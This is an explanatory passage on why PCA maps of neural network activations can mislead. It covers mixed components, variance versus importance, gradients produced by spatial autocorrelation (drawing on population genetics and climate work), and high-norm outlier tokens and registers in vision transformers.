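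A component also doesn't have to match a concept that the network uses. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary for neuroscientists, illustrates this with three sets of points that have the same principal components. One is an oval cloud, one consists of several clouds, and one traces the outline of a dinosaur. The components describe the oval cloud completely, but they don't show the separate clouds or the outline.

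A PCA map displays each position's scores, so separate clouds of activations can appear as separate colours. But the individual components may be mixtures. Suppose a network uses one direction for "fur" and another, 60 degrees away, for "shade", with equal strength. Fur and shade each occur in half of all patches, independently of each other. PCA can't choose both directions because its components have to be perpendicular. Instead, component 1 lies halfway between them and accounts for 75 percent of the variance, and component 2 is perpendicular to it and accounts for the other 25 percent.

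Patches with only fur then get the same score on component 1 as patches with only shade. Patches with both properties get the same score on component 2 as patches with neither. Together, the two components distinguish all four kinds of patch, so the map would show four colours. But it would be wrong to label one component "fur" and the other "shade", because each depends on both properties.

There can also be far more concepts than components. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) described the activations near the end of a ResNet with a dictionary of 10,000 directions, about five times the number of channels. They chose the dictionary's size, so 10,000 isn't a count of the concepts in the network. But principal components are perpendicular, so a space with about 2,000 channels has at most about 2,000 of them. If the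 network uses several times that many concepts, most of them can't have a principal component of their own, let alone one of the first three.

### Variance and importance

PCA ranks directions by how much the feature vectors vary along them, but how much a direction affects the network's output also depends on what the following layers do with it. Suppose the scores on component 1 have a standard deviation of 10, and the next layer multiplies them by 0.01. The scores on component 50 have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the next layer multiplies them by 2. Component 50 then contributes ten times as much variation to the result as component 1. PCA cannot detect this because it doesn't use the next layer's weights.

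In *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023) measured how many components a classifier needs at different depths. Their classifier, a small residual network called ResNet-18, sorted the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes with 92.5 percent accuracy. They took the activations after the initial pooling layer and after each of the eight residual blocks, and scaled every activation to mean zero and standard deviation one. They then fitted PCA to those from the training images and kept the first d components for many values of d.

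They then trained three simple classifiers on the scores:

- **Nearest neighbours** assigns an image to the class that is most common among the ten most similar training images.
- **Nearest class centre** compares an image with the average of each class.
- **A support vector machine (SVM)** looks for boundaries that separate the classes with as wide a margin as possible.

In the last three blocks, all three classifiers needed only two or three components to reach 90 percent of their best accuracy at a given layer. In block 5, they needed somewhat more, but accuracy still rose to the level of the full network within the first ten components and then stayed the same. In the second half of the network, the components needed to reach this 90 percent threshold carried only 20 to 40 percent of the variance, so most of the variance contributed little to the classification.

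Earlier layers gave a different result. The nearest-neighbour classifier improved up to about 100 components and then became clearly worse, while the class-centre classifier levelled off at about the same point. The SVM kept improving with more components and did best with the complete activations. At the start of the network, it needed a very large number of components to reach the 90 percent mark, and this number fell steadily with depth. The later components therefore contained information about the classes despite their low variance, but only the SVM could use it. If Harley and colleagues had tested only one of the other classifiers, they might have mistaken those components for noise.

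The small numbers in the late blocks don't show that three colours are enough for a PCA map of a deep layer. Harley and colleagues classified whole images, so each of their observations was all the activations of a layer for one image, whereas each observation in a PCA map is one position. Their dataset also has only ten classes. Near the end of a trained classifier, the activations of each class often gather closely around their average (neural collapse), and ten averages span at most nine dimensions. A network with a thousand classes could need many more. The figures of 20 to 40 percent are also for activations scaled to count equally, and could be different without the scaling.

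The study compares variance with information about the classes, but it doesn't test whether the network uses the low-variance components. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this in small networks trained to compute known functions. One network received 32 binary inputs and had to give two answers. The easy answer was the value of one input. The hard answer was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. After training, the network gave both answers with perfect accuracy, including on inputs that were not in its training data.

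*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up for neuroscientists, reports that in the layer just before the output, the easy answer accounted for over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one for only about 5 percent. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy answer, and hardly any trace of the hard one. A viewer would have concluded that the network computed only the easy answer.

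In the 2024 study, Lampinen and colleagues also tested the network with only the first two components kept. It still gave the easy answer perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. Performance on the hard one didn't recover until they kept at least four components. In networks that computed more easy answers, the hard one moved to still later components.

They then changed the activations directly to test whether the network used these directions. For each answer, they calculated the average difference between activations with and without it, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. The direction for the easy answer reversed all the easy answers and left the hard ones unchanged. The direction for the hard answer reversed all the hard answers with a smaller change, and left the easy ones unchanged unless the change was extremely large. The direction with little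 variance therefore fully controlled one of the network's two answers.

Two causes explain most of the imbalance. One is that networks learn easy properties first, and these keep a larger share of the variance. When the researchers trained the network on the hard answer first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. The other is that a network can compute a complicated property in several ways, which spreads its variance over more directions. When the researchers accounted for both causes, the gap disappeared. Properties present in 10 percent of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50 percent, although the network recognised both perfectly.

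In vision networks, it is hard to predict which property will take up the most variance. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to name the colour, texture and shape of an object in synthetic images. After the final pooling layer, colour took up the most variance in ordinary convolutional networks, while shape took up the most in ResNets, even though both kinds of network learned shape most slowly. When the images contained three objects and the networks also had to compare two of them, colour and texture took up more variance than shape in both kinds. These measurements use one vector per image, so they don't directly predict what a PCA map would show. But they make it risky to assume that the first component always represents the simplest property, or that a property missing from the first three components is unimportant to the network.

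The networks in these experiments were small and trained on artificial data, so large models might behave differently. Fel and colleagues studied a more realistic case, a ResNet trained on ImageNet photographs. They rated the complexity of each of 10,000 features by how early in the network a linear readout could recover it. Simple features, which were readable from early layers on, included detectors for grass, sky and lines. Complex ones included detectors for ears and other structured parts. The complex features tended to influence the network's decisions less.

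This result partly supports the use of variance. If simple features take up more variance and matter more, the first components should contain much of what the network relies on. But Fel and colleagues measured complexity and influence, not how many principal components each feature would need, so the argument combines two studies of very different networks. The argument also describes only a tendency, since complex features still contributed to the decisions.

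Lampinen and colleagues likewise argue in the follow-up that analyses of variance remain useful, because the properties that dominate the variance do affect the network's behaviour. Such analyses can't give a complete account, though. Giving all components equal weight wouldn't solve this, because many of them are noise. The small network has only two outputs, so at most two directions in its last hidden layer can affect its answers, however many units the layer has. Changing the activations along a direction shows whether that direction matters, but researchers usually use PCA or similar methods to choose which directions to test, so they may never test a property that these methods miss.

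## Why do gradients, bands and waves appear in PCA maps of smooth features?

Neighbouring positions tend to have similar feature vectors, which statisticians call spatial autocorrelation. The directions with the most variance can reflect this similarity alone, so a PCA map can show gradients, broad bands and waves even if the image contains no object and the features form no separate regions. Some geneticists began to interpret such patterns as traces of ancient migrations thirty years before the field learned that spatial autocorrelation alone can produce them.

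### From similar neighbours to waves

The score maps are the columns of US in the decomposition X = USVᵀ. Since XXᵀ = US²Uᵀ, each column of U is an eigenvector of XXᵀ, with a squared singular value as its eigenvalue, and each score map is one of these eigenvectors multiplied by its singular value. XXᵀ is the centred Gram matrix, an N × N table of inner products between the centred vectors at each pair of positions. The maps therefore depend only on how similar the positions are to one another, as measured by these inner products. Two layers with completely different channels give the same maps, apart from arbitrary signs, if their tables are the same.

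Applying the table to a pattern replaces the value at each position with a sum of the values at all positions, weighted by similarity. An eigenvector is a pattern that this operation scales without changing its shape. The eigenvalue is the scaling factor.

Now suppose that N positions form a ring, and that the inner product of two feature vectors depends only on the number of steps d between their positions. Call it k(d). Take a wave that completes m cycles around the ring, with the value cos(2πmj/N) at position j. The positions d steps to the left and right of j have equal weights, and their values add up to a multiple of the value at j:

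cos(2πm(j + d)/N) + cos(2πm(j − d)/N) = 2 cos(2πmd/N) cos(2πmj/N)

Every such pair contributes a multiple of the same value, so the whole sum is the original wave times a constant. The wave is therefore an eigenvector, and the same holds for a sine. The eigenvalue is

λₘ = Σ k(d) cos(2πmd/N),

where the sum runs over all N positions. The similarity rule k determines how much variance each wave gets, but it has no influence on the wave's shape. The eigenvectors are sines and cosines whether the channels respond to fur, to sky or to nothing recognisable. Centring removes only the constant pattern, with m = 0.

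A ring of eight positions shows the size of the effect. Let the similarity be 0.5 to the power of the distance, so that it is 1 for a position with itself, 0.5 for neighbours, 0.25 at two steps, and so on down to 0.0625 for opposite positions. For one cycle, the formula gives 1 + 0.71 + 0 − 0.18 − 0.06 = 1.47. The full list is:

| Pattern around the ring | Number of components | Eigenvalue of each | Combined share of variance |
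|---|---|---|---|
| One cycle | 2 | 1.47 | 56.6% |
| Two cycles | 2 | 0.56 | 21.7% |
| Three cycles | 2 | 0.41 | 15.7% |
| Alternating plus and minus | 1 | 0.31 | 6.0% |

This example has no distinct regions, because each position on the ring is exactly as similar to its left neighbour as to its right one. A map of the first three components would capture a seemingly respectable 67 percent of the variance. Yet if red showed the one-cycle cosine and green the one-cycle sine, the colours would change smoothly around the ring, and opposite sides would look like different regions.

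The two one-cycle waves have the same eigenvalue, so shifting both together around the ring by any amount gives an equally valid pair of components. The position that looks reddest is therefore arbitrary.

Smoother features concentrate more of the variance in the one-cycle pair, which carries 74 percent if similarity is multiplied by 0.8 at each step instead of 0.5. If different positions have no similarity at all, all seven eigenvalues are equal, any two components carry 29 percent, and waves no longer explain more variance than other patterns.

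### Rows and grids of patches

A row of image patches has two ends, unlike a ring. Its first component is roughly half a wave, high at one end and low at the other, which looks like a gradient. The second separates the middle of the row from both ends, and later ones divide it into more and narrower bands. In *Interpreting principal components analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (2008), Novembre and Stephens collect the mathematical results for rows, rings and grids. They also note that JPEG compression makes use of this effect by describing blocks of an image with fixed cosine patterns, which come close to the principal components and don't have to be recomputed for each image.

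For a line, the match with waves is approximate. According to *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014), it becomes exact only in the limit of very long signals, and its quality is difficult to judge for small patches of natural images. For regular lattices in any number of dimensions, Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, uses perturbation theory to link the components to the waves that fit the lattice. That result requires the statistics to be the same everywhere on the lattice (translational invariance), which isn't true of a photograph with one dog in it.

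A square grid adds a second problem. The smallest case has two rows and two columns. Let neighbours along a side have a similarity of 0.5 and diagonal neighbours 0.25. After centring, three patterns remain:

- left against right, with an eigenvalue of 0.75 and 43 percent of the variance
- top against bottom, also with 0.75 and 43 percent
- one diagonal pair against the other, with 0.25 and 14 percent.

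If we assign these patterns to the red, green and blue channels with suitable signs, min–max scaling colours the four positions white, red, green and blue. The map appears to show four different things, although the similarity rule treats all four positions alike. On a finer grid, the colours would blend into one another between the corners.

The horizontal and vertical patterns must have equal variance on any square grid if similarity falls off equally in both directions, because swapping rows and columns changes nothing. Call the two patterns h and v, their shared eigenvalue λ and the Gram matrix G. For any angle θ, then,

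G(h cos θ + v sin θ) = λ(h cos θ + v sin θ).

If features were perfectly symmetrical, a gradient at any angle would be as valid a first component as a horizontal one. Real features are never perfectly symmetrical, so software returns a definite direction, but a tiny asymmetry can determine that direction.

The shape of the picture can also determine the direction of the gradient in component 1. On a grid four positions wide and two high, with the same similarity of 0.5 per step, the gradient along the long side accounts for 31 percent of the variance and the one along the short side for 21 percent. In a wide photograph with smooth features, component 1 would therefore tend to vary from left to right, whatever the photograph shows.

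### The genetic maps of Cavalli-Sforza

Luca Cavalli-Sforza and his colleagues began publishing PCA maps of human genes in 1978. They used places as observations and the frequencies of gene variants as variables, much as activation maps use patches and channels. They mapped each component across a continent and interpreted the gradients and waves as signs of particular migrations, such as the spread of farmers across Europe. The maps were influential, but other geneticists disputed the interpretation for years.

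Novembre and Stephens compared the maps with simulations that contained no such migrations. They simulated a 31-by-31 grid of local populations in which neighbours exchanged migrants at a constant rate, so genetic similarity generally fell with distance. They sampled a 15-by-15 grid of these populations at 500 places in the genome and applied PCA. The first component was a gradient across the grid, and the second was a gradient perpendicular to it. The third usually looked like a saddle, with one pair of opposite corners high and the other low, and the fourth like a mound or a bowl. The published maps of real continents resembled these shapes.

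They ran the simulation ten times with the same settings. The angle of the first gradient differed from run to run, as the symmetry argument predicts, but in four runs the gradient happened to point in about the same direction, from north-west to south-east. About ten of the 45 pairs of runs roughly agreed on both gradients. The simulated histories were independent, so these agreements arose by chance, though they could easily have been mistaken for signs of a shared history. Similar gradients in two PCA maps are therefore weak evidence that the maps have a common cause.

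Some variations on the simulation are useful for reading feature maps:

- With ten times as much migration from north to south as from east to west, the four usual shapes disappeared, but the components were still clearly waves. The second one became a full wave where the symmetrical habitat had given a second gradient.
- When they sampled a line of 100 populations unevenly, mostly from the middle, the waves became distorted. An irregular shape therefore doesn't rule out the effect.
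- A standard significance test found 12 meaningful components, out of at most 49, in 50 individuals from a line of populations. A single process, exchange between neighbours, had produced all of them. Statistical significance shows that a component is more than random noise, but it doesn't show that it has a cause of its own.

The simulations show that the gradients can arise without migrations, but they don't rule out that the migrations happened. *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios* describes later work in which François and colleagues simulated the expansion of farmers into Europe with various amounts of interbreeding with the hunter-gatherers already there. These expansions often produced gradients at right angles to the direction of travel. The review attributes this to allele surfing, in which a gene variant becomes common by chance because it happens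 to be present at the front of an expanding population. So even when a real expansion produced a gradient, inferring the expansion's direction from the map can give the wrong answer.

Geneticists also looked for ways to remove the effect. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) combines a probabilistic form of PCA with kriging, a statistical model of how similarity falls with distance. The method aims to account for the smooth part of the variation separately, so that the components describe what remains. It takes about as much computation as PCA. On feature maps, a similar correction could remove part of an object along with the gradient if it attributed too much variation to distance, because objects are also smooth areas of similar features.

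### Brain recordings and climate fields

Neuroscientists often apply PCA to signals that change smoothly over time. In their commentary on Shinn's 2023 paper *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, Dyer and Kording report that Shinn obtained oscillating components from signals that didn't oscillate but were smooth in time or space, or shifted relative to one another. They trace the idea back to early work on vision, which found that PCA on smoothed images gives wave patterns. They consider the risk of misreading such components very general because so much of the world changes slowly over time and space.

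Repeating the analysis on other data from the same source doesn't reveal that the waves come from smoothness. If a layer's 768 channels are split at random into two halves and PCA is fitted to each, both halves give the same waves as long as similarity falls with distance in the same way in both. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that the waves represent objects.

Small time shifts can also make one signal appear as several components, through a different mechanism from smoothness. *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014) gives the example of neurons that all respond with the same bell-shaped signal z(t), but at slightly different times because researchers recorded them in different sessions. Neuron i has the response aᵢz(t + τᵢ), where aᵢ is its strength and τᵢ its delay. For small delays, z(t + τ) is approximately z(t) + τz′(t)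 + ½τ²z″(t), so the responses combine several patterns, the signal and its derivatives. In recordings from a memory task, the second and third components closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one, and the paper describes these two components as likely artefacts.

The same thing could happen in a feature map if several channels respond to one object at slightly different positions. Take a row of six positions and two channels:

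| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A + B (component 1) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| A − B (component 2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The last two rows show the components' patterns before centring and without their scale. Component 1 accounts for 70 percent of the variance and shows one broad object. Component 2 accounts for the other 30 percent and has opposite values on the left and right sides of the object, so a colour map would show two parts. The channels respond differently at the two sides only because one response is one position further to the right. The numbers in this example are invented, not measured from a trained network.

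Data processing can also add smoothness. Watson and Andrews (2023), in *Connectopic mapping techniques do not reflect functional gradients in the brain*, examined a method that looks for gradual changes in how parts of a brain region connect to the rest of the brain. Researchers usually smooth brain scans and interpolate them between coordinate systems before such an analysis, and both steps make neighbouring points more similar. Whether the method reproduced previously published gradients depended closely on particular features of this processing. They concluded that artificial autocorrelation may have confounded those gradients.

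Climate scientists have used PCA on gridded maps for decades, under the name empirical orthogonal functions. They treat times as observations and places as variables, so each component is a map. In *Challenges and alternatives to empirical orthogonal functions for earth system data* (2026), Shields, DeSantis and colleagues studied how reliably such maps can identify known climate patterns, using many runs of the same climate models started from slightly different conditions.

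Neighbouring components often changed places. In a reconstruction of past winter air pressure over the North Atlantic, components 2 and 3 account for 14.9 and 11.5 percent of the variance, so their order reverses if another dataset shifts the balance by 3.4 percentage points. Two patterns over the South Pacific are only about one point apart in the reconstruction. Across 17 climate models, the share of runs in which these two patterns swapped ranged from 0 to 93 percent. Shields and colleagues warn against treating the exact percentages as properties of the models, because the percentages depend heavily on which runs are counted. In a PCA map, such a swap would exchange two colours while the features stayed almost the same.

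Later components were also less stable than the first. Shields and colleagues fitted PCA to 16 overlapping hundred-year periods in each of three runs and compared the resulting maps in pairs. In every run, at least 88 percent of the pairs had a correlation above 0.8 for component 1, compared with 30 to 44 percent for component 3. The simulated climate was changing during these periods, so the differences don't come from PCA alone, but they are a reason to trust the third colour of a map less than the first.

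According to the paper, the patterns also depend on the chosen region and period, and rotating the components doesn't remove the dependence on region. In the four-by-two grid above, for example, lengthening the region in one direction changes which gradient comes first. Cropping a photograph likewise changes the region.

### Where smoothness in a feature map comes from

The wave derivation uses only a table of similarities, so it applies to activations as well as to genes and air pressure. But results from those fields don't show how closely a real network's features follow the rule it requires. Photographs make neighbouring features similar, because sky usually lies next to sky and fur next to fur. The network and the analyst can make them more similar.

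In a convolutional network, neighbouring positions receive input from overlapping parts of the image. If a layer averages three adjacent inputs at each position, neighbouring outputs share two of their three inputs. When the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between outputs is two thirds at one position apart, one third at two and zero at three. Overlapping inputs don't guarantee similar outputs, however, because a filter can give a pixel positive weight at one position and negative weight at the next, and the two outputs may then differ sharply.

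Interpolation has a stronger effect if an analyst enlarges the feature map before fitting PCA. Suppose two neighbouring patches have perpendicular vectors of equal length. The vector halfway between them is their average, and its cosine similarity with each is 0.71. Interpolation also reduces fine patterns more than broad ones. If a channel alternates between 1 and −1, every halfway value is 0, while a steady gradient keeps its full range. Gradients and broad bands therefore account for a larger share of the variance. Enlarging the finished score maps doesn't have this effect, because the components are already fixed.

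Vision transformer activations also encode position, and this signal dominated the early layers that Amir and colleagues examined. If the position vectors added to the tokens change smoothly across the grid and later layers preserve some of this information, a PCA map can show a gradient that is really present in the activations but wasn't caused by the photograph's content.

A gradient that comes from the position vectors should point the same way in every photograph, whereas one that comes from the content can point in any direction. Averaging the activation vectors at each place over many unrelated photographs would therefore cancel most of the content and leave the position part. Some content would remain, because most photographs have sky at the top and ground at the bottom. For horizontal gradients, mirroring one photograph from left to right is a cleaner test, because the part of the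 map that follows content should move to the other side while the part that follows position should stay where it was. But mirroring can't separate objects from smooth content, since both move with the photograph.

### When a gradient competes with an object

In a photograph with a clear object, the similarity between two patches' features doesn't depend only on the distance between them. Two neighbouring patches on either side of a dog's outline can differ far more than two distant patches of grass. The first component of such an image may therefore show the contrast between object and background instead of a gradient.

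If the feature vectors change steadily from the left edge of the image to the right, by a total distance L, this gradient contributes a variance of L²/12. An object contributes p(1 − p)D², as before. When the two changes run along perpendicular directions in feature space and the object is in the middle of the image, component 1 shows whichever contributes more variance. For an object that fills half the image, that is the gradient only if L is more than 1.73 times D. For an object that fills a tenth, L only has to be more than 1.04 times D. Component 1 can therefore show a gradual change instead of a small object, just as it can show a contrast such as that between sky and ground.

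The first component can also separate an object from its background, which leaves the gradients to the components shown in the other colours. Novembre and Stephens simulated a mixture of this kind with 50 individuals from the two ends of a line of populations and none from between. Component 1 separated the two groups. Components 2 and 3 were gradients inside one group each, and components 4 and 5 separated the middle of each group from its edges. If the groups were a dog and its background, the same calculation would give a map with a sharp outline and smooth shading on both sides. The outline would reflect a real division in the features, but the shading could appear without any further divisions within the dog or the background.

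This matters for the animals in the DINOv2 pictures because Oquab and colleagues fitted their second set of components only to patches on the objects. A dog seen from the side is a long, narrow region, so, as in the four-by-two grid, smoothness alone would tend to produce a gradient along its body, with different colours for the head and the tail. A change of colour from head to tail in a single photograph is therefore poor evidence that the network distinguishes body parts.

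The matching colours across photographs are much better evidence. If the features of three dogs were smooth within each photograph but had nothing in common between photographs, inner products between patches from different photographs would be close to zero before centring. In a joint fit, each dog's gradient would then lie along its own direction. One dog might vary mainly in red and another mainly in green, and there would be no reason for their heads to match. Smoothness within each photograph can't produce the match, so the network must represent something that the heads share.

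A shared position signal could still produce some of it if all the animals faced the same way and stood in the same part of the picture. It would not do so for animals in different poses, which Oquab and colleagues' examples include. These arguments follow from the algebra of PCA, but only measurements on the feature maps can show how much of the colour in published maps comes from smoothness.

### Waves that track something real

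Random data can produce a pattern that looks meaningful in a PCA map. *The purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, simulates random walks, in which each point equals the previous one plus random noise, and plots them on their first two principal components. A walk in five dimensions looks random, but one in 500 dimensions looks purposeful, moving steadily from left to right while its height on the second component falls and then rises.

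Random walks produce waves in PCA for much the same reason as the ring does. In a space with very many dimensions, independent random steps are almost perpendicular to each other, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between two points on the walk is proportional to the number of steps between them. The centred Gram matrix depends only on these squared distances, so it is nearly the same for every such walk, and its eigenvectors are half a wave, a full wave, one and a half waves and so on. One commenter puts the first component's share of the variance at 6/π², or 61 percent, at least. For a long walk in many dimensions, the next two components carry a quarter and a ninth as much as the first, bringing the total for all three to about 83 percent. If the vectors along a row of patches followed such a walk, the PCA map would show a clean gradient and have a very high explained variance.

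In an earlier project with a colleague, the author was misled by a similar plot of a random sampling process. It seemed to show a hidden bias, although all other measurements suggested that the process was behaving correctly. The post also warns about plots that follow activations from layer to layer. Many networks add each layer's output to the previous layer's, just as a random walk adds each step to the previous position. A curve in which one component grows with depth and another peaks in the middle layers may therefore reflect only accumulated changes.

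Another commenter on *the purposeful drunkard* replied that people can also be too quick to dismiss such curves. In the commenter's view, if a process develops in stages, the first component may track its progress, and the second may turn halfway through the development, even if that isn't halfway in time. The commenter's group had noticed this in a few systems but had proved only part of it, and the commenter advised readers to treat the account with caution.

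The greenish warbler, a songbird whose populations form a ring around the Tibetan plateau, is a better-documented example. The two ends of the ring meet in Siberia, but the birds there don't interbreed, so genetically the ring works like a line. Novembre and Stephens applied PCA to data on 62 genetic markers in these birds, leaving out five sites away from the central ring. Component 1 followed position along this line, and component 2 followed distance from its midpoint. Smoothness predicts these shapes, but they also reflect a real pattern in the birds, which become more genetically different with distance along the ring. The only mistake would be to look for a separate historical event behind each component. Component 3 had no clear relation to geography and mainly described variation among birds from eastern Siberia.

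A gradient in a PCA map can be informative in the same way. The distance rule from the previous section still holds, so the features at the gradient's two ends differ by at least the difference in their scores. But the gradient can't establish that the network divides the image into the regions a viewer sees, or that the gradient's direction means anything.

The order of the waves can help identify structure that smoothness doesn't explain. According to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), phantom oscillations typically have a different frequency in each component, and the lowest frequencies carry the most variance. The paper studied a network trained to predict properties of atomic nuclei, which learned a vector for each number of protons. The first two components of these vectors separated even numbers from odd ones. Smoothness would make neighbouring numbers similar, so it can't explain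 why a leading component separates them. In the ring example, the alternating pattern came last, with 6 percent of the variance.

*Monte Carlo SSA* applies the same reasoning more formally in a test for time series, which compares oscillations with those in "coloured" noise, noise that is random but correlated over time. For feature maps, simulated smooth data could serve as the corresponding control. A commenter on *the purposeful drunkard* suggested shuffling the data instead, but shuffling the positions would also destroy the smoothness, so any smooth feature map would differ clearly from its shuffled version, whether or not the image contained an object.

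## Why can a layer with good spatial information look noisy?

A few patch tokens with very long vectors can dominate the first principal components of a layer. The PCA map then shows bright specks on a flat or blotchy background, even if all the other tokens describe their patches well. These outliers can make the network's representation look less orderly than it is, which is the opposite of the effect smooth features can have.

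### Where outlier tokens arise and what they hold

LOST is an algorithm that finds objects without labels by comparing patch features. It worked well with the original DINO but poorly with DINOv2, even though DINOv2's features are very good for tasks such as segmentation. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) linked the problem to a small share of patch tokens whose norm (the length of the vector) was about ten times that of the others. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37 percent had a norm above 150.

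These tokens began to stand out around layer 15 of 40. They appeared only after the first third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. DeiT-III, which learns from class labels, and OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions, also had them at a smaller model size. The original DINO had none, and neither did a masked autoencoder, a network that learns by filling in hidden patches. Darcet and colleagues could not fully determine which aspects of training cause them.

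Outlier tokens mostly occur on patches that closely resemble their neighbours, such as plain background, and are more common near the edges of the image. Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens to test what information they hold. The probes correctly predicted the exact position of 41.7 percent of ordinary tokens but only 22.8 percent of outliers, and they reconstructed the pixels of outlier patches less accurately. Outliers were better for classifying the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft types, a classifier given one outlier token was right 79.1 percent of the time, compared with 17.1 percent for an ordinary token and 87.3 percent for the class token. On ImageNet, the gap was much smaller, at 69.0 percent for an outlier and 65.8 percent for an ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses the tokens of uninformative patches to store and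 process information about the whole image.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) identifies part of the mechanism. In a 12-layer OpenCLIP model, outliers appear after layer 6, and fewer than ten neurons in that layer seem to drive them. The researchers could move the outliers to any patch, or arrange them in a heart shape, by changing where such neurons were active.

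They also moved outliers onto words written over the object in an image to mislead CLIP, the model that OpenCLIP reproduces. The words then fooled the model in 7.5 percent of images, down from 50.5 percent. Painting over the words reduced the share by about as much. This supports the finding that a token loses its local content when it becomes an outlier.

### How two tokens can outweigh ninety-eight

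For example, a 10-by-10 grid might have 98 ordinary tokens of norm 1 and two outliers of norm 20. An object fills the left half of the image. Its ordinary tokens have the value 1 in channel 1, and those in the background have −1. Each half contains one outlier, which points along a channel of its own.

PCA ranks directions by the sum of squared deviations from the mean. The contrast between object and background contributes 98, and each of the two outliers contributes 20² × (1 − 1/100), or 396, for a total of 890. The first two components hold 89 percent of the variance, but they only separate the outliers from each other and from everything else. The object appears in the third component, which holds 11 percent. With a third outlier of norm 20 in yet another direction, the object would no longer appear in the map, although the three displayed components would hold 92 percent of the variance.

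At norm 10, the ratio that Darcet and colleagues report, an outlier contributes 99, about as much as the object. In a real layer, ordinary tokens vary in many directions, so each contrast is weaker. If the object accounted for only a fifth of the ordinary variation, an outlier of norm 4.5 would contribute more than the object. Outliers do less damage if they all point the same way, because they then occupy only one component.

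Clipping the colours at the 1st and 99th percentiles doesn't reliably solve the problem. If 2 percent of the tokens are outliers with high scores on the same component, the 99th percentile is an outlier's score, so the ordinary tokens still share nearly one colour. A tighter limit would spread them over more colours without changing the components, so the map would magnify the ordinary tokens' small variation along the outliers' directions. That variation may have little to do with the objects in the image.

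### Registers and later remedies

To remedy this, Darcet and colleagues trained networks with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch. The network can use these tokens for image-wide information, and the analyst discards them at the output. In all three kinds of model they tested, the patch tokens no longer had unusually large norms, and the artefacts disappeared from maps of the first component.

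This method requires retraining the network from scratch. Jiang and colleagues instead add one blank token to an already trained network and shift the activity of the responsible neurons onto it. When they switched those neurons off, the accuracy of an OpenCLIP model on ImageNet fell by about 20 percent, so the network needs the large activations somewhere.

The table shows results without and with registers. The segmentation (ADE20k dataset) and depth (NYUd dataset) results come from layers trained on top of the frozen features. The object discovery score is the percentage of VOC 2007 images in which LOST located an object correctly.

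| Model | Registers | Source | Segmentation, higher is better | Depth error, lower is better | Object discovery, higher is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | Trained | Darcet and colleagues | 38.9 → 39.1 | 0.511 → 0.512 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | Trained | Darcet and colleagues | 26.6 → 26.7 | 0.702 → 0.661 | 38.8 → 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | Trained | Darcet and colleagues | 46.6 → 47.9 | 0.378 → 0.366 | 35.3 → 55.4 |
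| DINOv2 | Added later | Jiang and colleagues | 48.2 → 49.1 | 0.387 → 0.378 | 32.2 → 53.8 |
| OpenCLIP | Added later | Jiang and colleagues | 40.2 → 40.3 | 0.603 → 0.595 | 30.8 → 30.9 |

The specks disappeared in every case, but segmentation improved by at most 1.3 points. A trained layer can learn to ignore directions in which only the outliers have large components, so it could already extract most of the spatial information from the features that looked noisy. LOST compares patches directly, without a trained layer, so it is as vulnerable to long vectors as PCA is.

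Registers didn't improve object discovery with OpenCLIP, probably because Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on that model's values instead of its keys. They saw spots in the results from keys and queries, but not in those from values, even without registers. Maps of the keys and values from one layer may therefore differ in how noisy they look.

Darcet and colleagues also probed the ordinary tokens separately. The probe predicted the correct position for 66.3 percent of them in a model without registers and 65.8 percent in a model with four registers. Pixel reconstruction error was 15.9 and 16.0, respectively. The ordinary patches therefore held about the same local information in both models, which differed mainly in the presence of outliers.

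In *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) add registers to a finished network with a short extra round of training. They shift and mirror a photograph many times, move the resulting features back into place and average them. The artefacts don't move with the photograph's content, so averaging weakens them. A copy of the network with registers then learns to reproduce the averaged features. CLIP's average score rose from 32.2 to 41.9 over eight tests of segmenting images into classes given only by name. This is a much larger gain than the segmentation gains in the table, perhaps because no segmentation layer had learned to work around the artefacts. The extra training also changed some of the network's own weights, so the gain may not come from the registers alone.

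Some models need more than one correction. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that outliers are much more severe in SigLIP2, another model trained on images and text. The paper therefore adds a register to the finished network and repeats the procedure if a second set of outliers appears.

Removing large norms doesn't guarantee that information about an object stays on the object. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, found the patch most similar to the network's summary of the whole image and checked whether it lay inside the box around the object. It did for 68.4 percent of images with a ResNet but only 42.7 percent with a vision transformer, and adding registers lowered the second figure slightly, to 41.5 percent. The original DINO transformer has no high-norm tokens but reached only 45.3 percent. Shi and colleagues argue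 that transformers spread information about the object into background patches because their training rewards only a correct description of the whole image. PCA doesn't use similarity to the summary, so these figures don't show how often a PCA map would misplace an object.

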